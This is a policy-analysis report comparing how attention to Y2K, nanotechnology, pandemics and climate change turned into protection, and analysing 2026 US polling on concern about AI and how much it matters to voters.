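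Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, drew wide attention to the problem in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study for Congress and urged President Clinton to put someone in charge of the federal response. Attention grew as the date approached. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first Y2K meeting in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, said that probably half of the delegates weren't sure why they were there. By the next meeting, six months later, nearly all the countries had started serious national programmes.

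Unlike AI risk, the Year 2000 computer problem had an exact date that everyone knew and no government or company could postpone. A manager could count back from 1 January 2000, work out when repairs had to begin, and drop the less important systems if time ran short.

Preparing was very expensive. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collects several estimates:

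| Who spent it | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| US government and businesses | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| US government and businesses | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| US government and businesses | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| The whole world | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
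| The whole world | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

Nobody had agreed on how to count the cost, and some of the money paid for new equipment that organisations would have bought later anyway.

Governments compelled relatively little of this work. A broken payroll system would harm the company that used it, so most companies had good reason to make repairs once their managers understood the problem. The main US laws made cooperation easier. One, passed in 1998, limited the liability of companies that shared information about the bug in good faith. Congress also held many hearings, and the Senate committee wrote hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies. The committee believed the letters helped move responsibility from technical staff to senior managers. If so, attention from politicians did lead to preparation in this case, although the committee was judging its own work.

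When the date arrived, little went wrong. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, Medicare payments were late, a spy satellite system worked less well, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Engineers fixed most of the faults quickly. The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but many other people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

The quiet new year can't settle this argument, because it would have been quiet whether the repairs worked or the danger was minor. A safeguard that prevents a disaster also removes the most obvious evidence that it was needed, so good preparation can look like a false alarm.

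The experience of those who prepared less is more useful evidence. The economist John Quiggin and other sceptics argued that countries and small firms that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. Most analysts thought Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and none of the three had a disaster. Even the Senate committee found the lack of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising".

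The committee suggested four explanations:

- Americans had poor information about other countries, and often didn't know how much their power or telephone systems depended on computers.
- Many countries did a lot of repair work in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier. Some simply set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.
- Multinational companies fixed their own systems abroad and pressed their host countries to prepare.
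- Organisations that were behind switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

These explanations are plausible, but they also suggest that some places could have prepared later and more cheaply. Waiting was easier for them because others had already paid to develop the tools. If everyone had waited, those tools might not have existed.

A simple calculation shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose someone initially thinks the bug was equally likely to have been a serious danger or a minor one. The chances in this table are invented.

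| What happens | Chance if the bug was serious | Chance if it was minor | New belief that it was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-prepared country has a quiet new year | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| A poorly prepared country has a quiet new year | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| A poorly prepared country has a quiet new year after late repairs and with manual backups | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The well-prepared country's experience hardly changes anyone's mind about how serious the danger was. The poorly prepared country's experience is good evidence that the danger was minor, but weaker evidence if late repairs and backups prevented much of the harm.

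The records of what went wrong are also unreliable. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported faults there. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Y2K committee, told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Poor records could hide many small failures, but probably not a collapsed bank or a long blackout.

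Whether the Y2K spending was worthwhile probably depends on the kind of system. Engineers found real faults in many business programs by setting a test computer's clock forward. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Because they had prepared, people learned before the deadline that the fear of failing chips was greatly exaggerated. Fixing payroll and banking software was probably worth much of its cost, but some of the spending on chips and less important systems was probably wasted.

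### What the three had in common, and what AI shares

Because these cases all ended well, the features they share may not be what made them succeed. The cases still help show where preparing for AI is likely to be harder.

All three alarms came from people with relevant expertise, as did the main warnings about AI. The experts on the earlier dangers could also describe a specific mechanism, such as CFCs releasing chlorine that destroys ozone or programs misreading two-digit years. Some AI risks are nearly as specific, such as a model giving someone instructions for making a pathogen. Others, such as how people might lose control of a very capable system, are much harder to describe precisely.

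People could also reduce each danger without giving up the technology. Biologists kept splicing genes, households kept their refrigerators, and companies kept their computers. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) describes the Cambridge hearing as having paved the way for the city to become the world's centre of biotechnology research. Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, but the local rules clearly didn't drive them out. By contrast, nobody yet has a method of building the most capable AI that experts agree is safe. Developers can keep dangerous information out of a model's answers some of the time, but that is closer to a partial fix than to a safe method of building the model.

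In these cases, someone also had power over the people who needed to change. NIH controlled research grants, the EPA could regulate under a 1977 law, and company directors could order their staff to fix software. Private investors pay for most work on frontier models, so no public funder can set conditions as NIH did. As in the CFC industry, a small number of companies make the most important AI products, which should make AI easier to regulate. The AI company leaders who asked for a slowdown in September 2026 are in some ways in the position DuPont was in in 1986, since each would find restraint easier if it also bound their competitors. But DuPont could expect to sell substitutes once the restrictions came in, while an AI company that slows down has nothing similar to sell.

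The incentive to prepare was strongest for Y2K, because an organisation that ignored the bug would bear much of the damage itself. A company that releases a dangerous AI model may harm mostly other people. In this respect AI is closer to CFCs, which damaged an ozone layer that nobody owned. It took binding law to end CFC production.

The earlier dangers also changed slowly or not at all. Two-digit dates were the same problem in 1999 as in 1993, and the chemistry of chlorine didn't change while diplomats negotiated. That gave people time to correct a weak first attempt, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. AI models, by contrast, may be much more capable by the time rules for them take effect. Of the three responses, the Montreal Protocol is therefore probably the best one to copy, because its members can strengthen it quickly when the evidence changes. They first tightened it significantly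 only three years after the 1987 agreement, but they were dealing with a danger that scientists could measure.

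## Earlier technologies where concern faded or protection failed

Concern about nanotechnology, pandemics and climate change has led to much less protection, for different reasons. Newspapers warned that nanotechnology could produce self-replicating machines, which never appeared. Governments prepared for pandemics after each outbreak and then let much of the preparation lapse. Climate change has stayed in the news for decades and led to thousands of laws, but global emissions have kept rising.

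### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means working with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that machines of this size might one day copy themselves. In *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, the science writer Philip Ball explains that a few rogue machines could, by repeated doubling, soon become a swarm that takes living things apart for material. Drexler imagined that the swarm might look like "grey goo". By one estimate, it would convert all life on Earth in only three or four hours.

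The idea reached a wide public in the early 2000s. Michael Crichton published a thriller about an escaped swarm in 2002, and early the next year the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on making nanomaterials. Newspapers then reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Highfield (2003), in *Small cause for concern*, pointed out that the idea was the plot of a science-fiction novel. In 2004 the prince linked nanotechnology with a possible disaster like thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects. Physics World described an "extraordinary media fuss".

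Headlines about the risks of nanotechnology were dramatic but few. Friedman and Egolf (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*, searched 29 American and British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009 and found an average of 36.7 articles a year about the risks, little more than one per outlet. (Chemistry World's *Newspaper articles are generally positive about nanotech, according to latest analysis* treats this as the average for each country, which would still be fewer than three per outlet.) The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* reports another analysis, in which 24% of American news items on nanotechnology mentioned a risk, most often that of losing money on an investment.

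American coverage of nanotechnology's risks kept growing for a while after the grey goo stories. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* counted 36 articles in 2005 and 57 in 2006, when the coverage was starting to include regulation.

Governments responded mainly by paying for research. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Congress wanted to keep the United States ahead in a promising industry, but it also ordered a study of responsible development that had to cover self-replicating machines.

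The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering whether fears about nanotechnology were justified. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The working group was more concerned about manufactured particles so small that they might behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same material. It recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals, and that the government pay £5–6 million a year for a research centre on their safety.

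The government didn't fund the centre. In 2007 its advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, found that it had spent an average of about £600,000 a year on research into nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. In the United States, federal agencies reported spending $37.7 million on such research in 2006, a little under 3% of their nanotechnology budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that about 18% of this money had gone to projects that weren't mainly about risk. American spending later rose to roughly $100 million a year by 2012, when few people were still talking about grey goo.

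By 2009 newspapers were paying little attention even to reports of actual harm. That year Chinese doctors linked nanoparticles to severe lung disease in seven factory workers, two of whom died, though other scientists doubted the link. *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies* (Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele, 2012) found that English-language print media hardly mentioned the case, although online media covered it more.

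People were sensible to stop worrying about grey goo. Nobody has built a self-replicating machine of the kind Drexler described, and a law against one in 2003 would not have protected anyone. The scare may have been useful, because it gave the British government a reason to commission a study that identified a more realistic hazard.

The response to that hazard was slow. In 2008, researchers found that some long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. European chemicals law didn't require specific safety information about nanomaterials until 2020, 16 years after the British report. No known disaster has resulted, but diseases caused by asbestos can take decades to appear, so it may be too early to call the delay harmless.

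### Pandemics: panic and neglect

Pandemics are a clearer case of failure because outbreaks kept showing that the danger was real. SARS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. In 2005 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that requires countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks. Countries had until 2012 to build these capacities but faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and only about a fifth said they had met it.

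The US Congress provided emergency money quickly after each disease scare. It provided $6.1 billion in 2005 and 2006, when people feared that bird flu would start to spread between humans. It made up to $7.65 billion available after a new influenza virus appeared in 2009, and $5.4 billion during the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013.

Routine funding shrank over the same period. The main federal grant for preparedness in state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. A similar programme for hospitals lost nearly half its budget. Both cuts are larger after adjusting for inflation. The WHO cut its planned spending on outbreaks and crises from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15, and the smaller budget took effect just as Ebola began to spread.

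Critics call this a cycle of panic and neglect. It resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that a new outbreak restarts it every few years. The US government, for example, handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

South Korea, however, prepared after an earlier outbreak. MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015. The country then changed its law so that officials could approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first COVID-19 test kit on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases.

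### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The average was about 40, and the three organizations warned that no country was fully prepared. The COVID-19 pandemic began within a few months, providing an unusually direct test of whether anyone can measure readiness in advance.

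Early results looked bad for the index. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by their average rank on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. New Zealand, which was only joint 35th in the world on the index, came first. The correlation between the countries' index rankings and their pandemic rankings was −0.41, meaning that countries the index rated highly tended to do worse.

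Some of these data were poor. The recovery rate, recoveries divided by cases, was 0.45% for Britain and 124% for New Zealand. The British figure must reflect how the country recorded recoveries, and a rate above 100% is impossible. Abbey and colleagues acknowledged that the measure had limited use. But the index would still perform badly without it, because the United States and Britain would be among the worst five on the other three measures.

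*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* tested both the index and an older WHO assessment of preparedness. Neither was a good predictor of deaths by mid-2020. Countries with higher scores again had somewhat more recorded deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO assessment.

Preparing for a pandemic is unlikely to increase deaths, so researchers looked for other explanations. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and age is the most important risk factor for dying of COVID-19. They also count deaths better. Some countries with weak testing missed so many deaths that the true number was 50 to 100 times the official one. A country could therefore look successful because its population was young or because it undercounted deaths.

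The link between index scores and death rates also depended on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. This link had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's makers would have expected, with a correlation of −0.55. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that the apparent harm from preparedness came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

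*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defence of the index. It compared 183 countries using excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times. To allow for age, it used the American COVID-19 death rate for each age group to calculate how many deaths to expect in every other country, then divided each country's excess deaths by that number. If American rates implied 10,000 deaths in a country and it had 15,000, its ratio would be 1.5.

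The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. Allowing for national income, a country that scored five points higher had a ratio about 0.21 lower on average. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found the same reversal. Higher scores were associated with slightly more reported deaths after 300 days. Once the researchers had corrected for missing deaths and age, each 10% rise in the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths.

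The dispute isn't over, because the result depends on which estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they tried estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, which they say rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, they did not find the relationship. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so every estimate for them comes partly from a statistical model. A model that uses the quality of health care to estimate deaths could produce some of the relationship by itself. Several of the study's researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

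Even taken at face value, a correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for only about 15% of the differences between countries. The separate parts of the index varied widely in how well they predicted the outcome:

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Health capacity in clinics, hospitals and community care | −0.41 |
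| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last three correlations are too weak to distinguish from chance. This casts some doubt on the six-step scale, which treats trained staff and realistic drills as better evidence than plans. However, the index scores are based on public documents, so a country could get credit for holding a drill whether or not the drill exposed any problems. The stronger correlation for effective government also includes the effect of wealth, since these figures don't adjust for income. Still, a country whose government works well in ordinary times may be better protected than one with an impressive emergency plan it can't carry out.

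The makers of the GHS Index accepted part of the criticism. In 2022 they described research in the *BMJ* on whether the 2019 edition had measured the right things, and the GHS Index website listed social, political and governance conditions first among the findings. After the 2023 study, they maintained that the vast majority of countries with strong capacities had kept mortality lower than less prepared countries.

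The United States had the highest preparedness score and more than a million COVID-19 deaths. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, found that better-prepared countries generally had lower mortality and treated the American result as an exception. The public health researcher Ashish Jha (2020) told Congress that the country had largely failed to adopt decisive, evidence-based policies. Laboratories and expert staff can't save many lives if political leaders don't use them or the public doesn't trust them. Similarly, an AI safety institute could find a dangerous model and fail to persuade anyone to act.

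### Climate change

Attention to climate change has lasted much longer than attention to nanotechnology. It rose sharply in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. It rose again in 2006 and 2007, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a major United Nations scientific assessment appeared, and in 2019, when millions of students joined school strikes. Interest fell between these peaks but never disappeared.

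The climate treaties were mostly weaker than the Montreal Protocol. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set some, but only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries must submit plans, but they choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Kyoto and Paris came from scheduled negotiations and didn't coincide with the three peaks in attention.

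National laws sometimes followed the peaks more closely. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, and the European Union made its target of net-zero emissions by 2050 legally binding in 2021. The US Congress approved large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, then ended many of them early in 2025. Researchers at the London School of Economics have recorded more than 5,000 climate laws and policies worldwide.

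Greenhouse gas emissions still grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, or by about half in total. Growth has since slowed to 0.8% a year. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly less than in 2024, but the difference is too small to show that they have peaked. These figures come from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which summarises the latest yearly assessment by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

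*UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a post on the blog Desdemona Despair, reprints part of UNEP's summary. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5 °C of warming, the limit countries agreed in Paris to pursue. Its most ambitious remaining path back to 1.5 °C requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, but current pledges would achieve 11–15%.

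Emissions might have risen faster without the laws, so their rise doesn't prove that the laws failed. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. It found that policies for the electricity sector cut the sector's emissions by an average of 9% compared with what would otherwise have happened, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026). Carbon taxes and similar measures cut emissions by 5–13% in the sectors studied. UNEP warned that these results came from particular places and periods and might not apply everywhere.

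*联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), a report on the same assessment by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that countries or sectors made 69 large emission cuts between 2000 and 2020, 63 of them within two years of a new or stronger policy. This timing is weaker evidence that the policies caused the cuts than it seems, because if a country introduces or strengthens some climate policy every two years, all of its large cuts will come within two years of a policy, whatever caused them.

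The growth of renewable energy is more impressive. Between 2013 and 2025 the world added three times as much renewable power capacity as forecasters had expected in 2015, and seven times as much solar. Xinhua reports that solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 7% of that year's total emissions. Government support was partly responsible for the growth. German subsidies helped create a mass market for solar panels, and Chinese industrial policy helped make them cheap.

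Forecasts of warming have also fallen. Around the time of the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected about 3–3.5 °C by the end of the century, and it now expects 2.8 °C under current policies. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, attributes 0.1 °C of one year's drop to better methods. Progress can also reverse. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, reported expected warming of 2.3–2.5 °C if countries kept all their pledges, but a year later UNEP raised the figure to 2.6 °C, partly because the United States had left the Paris Agreement.

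Climate policy has therefore reduced the danger without controlling it. Unlike the makers of CFCs, fossil fuel companies sold something that almost every part of the economy needed, and for a long time the alternatives cost more. Downs thought the public would tire of this kind of problem once it learned what solving it would require. Many people stayed worried, but they didn't give the issue enough weight to make governments act faster.

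Partial success might help less with AI than with climate change. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere reduces the harm a little. Catching nine out of ten dangerous AI models would also be valuable, but the tenth could still cause a catastrophe.

### Comparing the six cases

The table adds these three cases to recombinant DNA, ozone and the Year 2000 problem.

| Case | Peak of attention | Plan ready? | Binding measure | Tested result |
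|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–77 | Yes, scientists had agreed on safeguards before the main public alarm | Conditions on US research grants and a city ordinance | The feared harms never appeared, but they may never have been likely |
| Ozone | 1974–75 and 1985–87 | Largely, with a tested theory, a US law and a framework treaty | Montreal Protocol of 1987, which members later strengthened | Ozone is recovering |
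| Year 2000 problem | 1998–99 | Yes, engineers knew how to make the repairs | Few, since most owners had their own reasons to act | Little went wrong, but some of the work was probably unnecessary |
| Nanotechnology | 2003–06 | Partly, for nanoparticles | European rules on nanomaterials, some only from 2020 | Grey goo never appeared, and the long-term effects of some particles are uncertain |
| Pandemics | 2003, 2005–06, 2009 and 2014 | On paper in many countries | International Health Regulations, without penalties | Results against COVID-19 varied widely, and the top-scoring country did badly |
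| Climate change | 1988, 2006–07 and 2019 | Partly, but many alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive | Kyoto Protocol and many national laws | Emissions are higher than in 1990, but expected warming has fallen |

Having a plan ready seems to help, since the three best outcomes came where people knew what to do. But six cases can't establish this, especially famous ones whose outcomes people already knew.

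The choice of which cases to retell can even make a pattern appear where none exists. Suppose that 100 dangers alarmed the public, 50 with a plan ready and 50 without, and that the public ended up well protected from 10 in each group, so the plans made no difference. If writers mostly describe the 10 successes that had a plan and the 40 failures that didn't, readers will conclude that preparation is decisive.

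The cases aren't fully independent. Diplomats modeled the climate negotiations on the ozone treaties, starting with a general convention and adding limits later. This approach worked much better for ozone, where the industry had substitutes to sell. Success with one technology is therefore a poor guide to another if the incentives are different.

A few cases can still disprove a claim that something always happens. Climate change shows that long-lasting attention doesn't guarantee adequate protection. Recombinant DNA shows that experts can set up safeguards before most people have heard of a danger. To find out how often attention leads to protection, we would need a list of every technology whose risks received heavy coverage in a given period, including forgotten scares.

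## Does public concern about AI become political demand?

Most Americans worry about AI and tell pollsters they want the government to regulate it. But when pollsters ask which issues matter most, AI ranks far behind prices, jobs and health care. It moved up quickly in autumn 2026, from a very low starting point.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several national polls asked Americans about AI within about three weeks of each other. In one, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online from 17 to 20 September. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Most respondents (69%) said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

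Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Almost three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

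Reuters and Ipsos polled again over six days ending on 5 October. According to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results, 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, including a third of Republicans, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The AP-NORC poll of late September found that majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll with *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, found a wide gap in the share who called the risks "very serious", with independents in between at 45%. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found the narrowest gap in *More Anxious than Hopeful,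 Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should limit the building of data centres (商傳媒) | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly (商傳媒) | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
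| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

A Republican who doesn't think AI's risks are very serious may still want more rules for it. So it seems possible that voters in both parties would support a law, at least while neither party's leaders campaign hard against one.

### How much of the concern is new

The longest useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 52% in August 2023. It was still about 50% in 2025, after the headlines of 2023 had passed. Similarly, people stayed concerned about the environment after they had stopped talking about it.

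Answers to other questions have changed more slowly since then. In September 2025 YouGov found that 44% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 13% a positive one. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives 45% and 17% for the same series in February 2026. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

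Reuters and Ipsos recorded a new high in September, when 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. However, they had only been asking since March, and chance alone can easily produce a three-point difference between two polls of this size. Saad found a more convincing rise, of seven points in a year to 27%, in the share of workers who fear that technology could make their own job obsolete. Support for more regulation also rose in Navigator's polls, from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026.

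Most of the worried half of the public had been worried since 2023, so the alarm of September 2026 probably didn't make many more people worried.

### Why support looks firmer than it is

The polls on the pace of AI show how much wording matters. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 77% chose one of the two most cautious: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac results. About a third of Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while Quinnipiac mentioned safety in its answer options.

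Pollsters also tend to overstate support for a proposal when they ask only whether people agree with it, because some people agree with almost anything. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. When they put the opposite statement to a similar group, about 57% agreed with that too. Either result alone would have suggested that a majority held a clear view.

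The usual remedy is to make people choose between two alternatives. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% chose staying ahead. This is a better test than asking whether safety is important, though few people like to choose against "safely and responsibly". Without a forced choice, people can support both goals. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to promoting innovation. That result is of little use to a lawmaker who has to trade one for the other.

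Many people also give opinions on things they know almost nothing about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third gave an opinion. Few Americans can know what an independent safety standard for a frontier model would require, so some of the 86% who support one are reacting to the words "independent" and "safety". When Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society, half of respondents were unsure or skipped the question.

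The majorities are real despite these problems. Quinnipiac's respondents supported safety standards by 86% to 9%, and only an enormous bias could reverse that. The question did mention slower development as a drawback, but most respondents wanted that anyway. Companies opposing a real bill would run advertisements about lost jobs, higher prices or China, and support would probably fall. The polls are better evidence that voters would tolerate strict AI laws than that they would punish a politician for failing to pass them.

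### What people worry about

Jobs are the most widespread worry. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of foreign competition for jobs (74%), big companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Yet only 27% of workers worry that technology will make their own job obsolete. Most people apparently expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own, which may be one reason they don't vote on the issue.

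Navigator asked people to choose the two problems that concerned them most from a list. "Safety and security" came first with 44%, and the economy and society tied at 35%. The safety category included scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% figure doesn't show how many people were worried about extinction.

Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Still, 62% of respondents in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Opposition to letting the US government use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57%.

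The "potentially" in Quinnipiac's survival question makes it easy to express concern. Someone who thought the chance was 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are probably a better guide to how many people take the possibility seriously.

The evidence of worry about children is less direct. The social harms on Navigator's list included students failing to develop the skills they need, along with fake content and dependence on AI. More mothers were anxious about AI than hopeful (46% to 21%), while more fathers were hopeful than anxious (37% to 29%). But women in general were more anxious than men by a similar margin, so having children may not explain the difference.

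Data centres worry people for more local reasons, such as noise and electricity bills. In October, 56% of registered voters supported limits on building them. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), found in 2025 that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. Data centres may turn concern into political pressure more easily than any other AI issue. Residents know where the building will go, who has to approve it and when the hearing is, whereas people worried about an AI system escaping human control have no such hearing to attend. Local opposition could slow AI companies down if it spreads, but blocking a data centre doesn't make any model safer.

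### Concern against salience

Gallup runs the best-known test of an issue's salience. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offered no list of answers. Less than half a percent named "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, while 28% named the government and poor leadership. The technology category had also stayed below half a percent in every earlier month that year except April, when it reached 1%. People could name more than one problem, and the answers added up to 133%, so a one-answer limit doesn't explain AI's low figure.

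Economic worries were far more common. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that 38% of people named an economic problem in August and 31% in September. The real figure for AI could be a little higher, because Gallup might count an answer like "AI will take our jobs" under unemployment. It could also be lower, because not every complaint about technology is about AI.

In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults a similar question and reported no separate category for AI. The economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%. "Other" got 7%, so few people could have named AI unless they counted it as an economic problem.

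Slightly more respondents choose AI when they see it on a list. In a July poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% chose AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2% put it second. A September poll of 1,502 registered voters placed AI last of 13 issues they cared about, even though half of them said it was moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that the September poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had fought. That organisation would have liked a higher ranking, which makes the low one more believable.

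| Question | Date in 2026 | AI or technology | Inflation or cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, no list (Gallup) | July | Under 0.5% | 11% |
| Most important issue, from a list (Puck) | July | 2% | 29% |
| First or second most important, from a list (Puck) | July | 4% | 45% |
| Among the top five for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | October | 21% | 61% |

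The last row is the most encouraging for people who want action on AI, but also the easiest to misread. Each respondent picked five issues, so the percentages add up to about 500, and 21% is the share who included AI among their five, not the share who ranked it first. The trend is more informative. That share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue Navigator tested grew as much over the year, and AI drew level with crime and taxes.

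Concern barely changed over those months, while this measure of salience nearly doubled between August and October. So the September alarm seems mainly to have led people who were already worried to give AI a higher priority. It isn't clear that this will last. The rise came with a peak in news coverage, and Downs would have expected it to fade with the coverage. The rise also didn't displace other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published on 29 October, reported that the economy, health care and the war in Iran led voters' priorities.

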